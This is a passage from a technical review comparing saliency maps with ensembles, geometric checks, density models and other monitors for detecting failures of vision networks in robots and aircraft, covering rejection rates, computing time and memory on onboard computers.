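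In their results, 17.6% of the additional images rejected when the image-property monitor joined the other two were failures. This was no better than random rejection, because 17.6% of all the images the other two had accepted were failures. When the internal-feature monitor joined the other two, 39% of the additional rejections were failures, twice the 19.5% expected from random rejection. A saliency score should also have to beat random rejection when added to other monitors.

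### Computing cost

There seem to be no published measurements of backward passes on small onboard computers, so the comparison has to rely on estimates. A backward pass that computes only pixel derivatives needs about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because both multiply by each layer's weights once.

The small robot network of Carlotti and colleagues has 179,000 parameters and takes 6.5 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card. It outputs two image coordinates, a distance and a heading. A saliency map for all four outputs needs four backward passes, which would bring the total to about 33 milliseconds per image. On a computer ten times slower, adding the saliency map would reduce the robot's estimates from 15 per second to three.

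An ensemble of five such networks would take the same time, and an ensemble of that size detected driving failures better than saliency maps did. However, the ensemble has to be trained, while a saliency map can be computed for an existing network.

Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. A forward pass can discard each layer's output once later layers have used it, but the backward pass used to compute saliency needs many of these outputs again. If the first layer of the robot network has 16 channels at the full resolution of 640 by 360 pixels, its output alone takes 15 megabytes in 32-bit precision, while five copies of the network's weights take less than 4 megabytes. Some software for small computers also doesn't support backward passes.

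The geometric checks are much faster to compute than saliency maps. Meta Pose added 44 milliseconds to a pipeline that took 330. If the keypoint network takes only 100 of those 330 milliseconds, a single backward pass would take more than twice as long as Meta Pose's extra step, and the 16 saliency maps for both coordinates of eight keypoints would take 1.6 seconds. The runway network of Valentin, Katz and colleagues processes 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, and its residual check adds only a small least-squares problem.

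The density model also needs little computation because it extracts the image's features once and runs only its small encoder and decoder repeatedly. The two dropout methods in the same comparison used 100 forward passes per image, so a saliency map of a few outputs would need less computation than either.

A system can compute fewer saliency maps by first filtering estimates with the signals that take less compute. If those signals reject 30% of the estimates, only the other 70% need a map, and these include the confident errors that saliency might catch.
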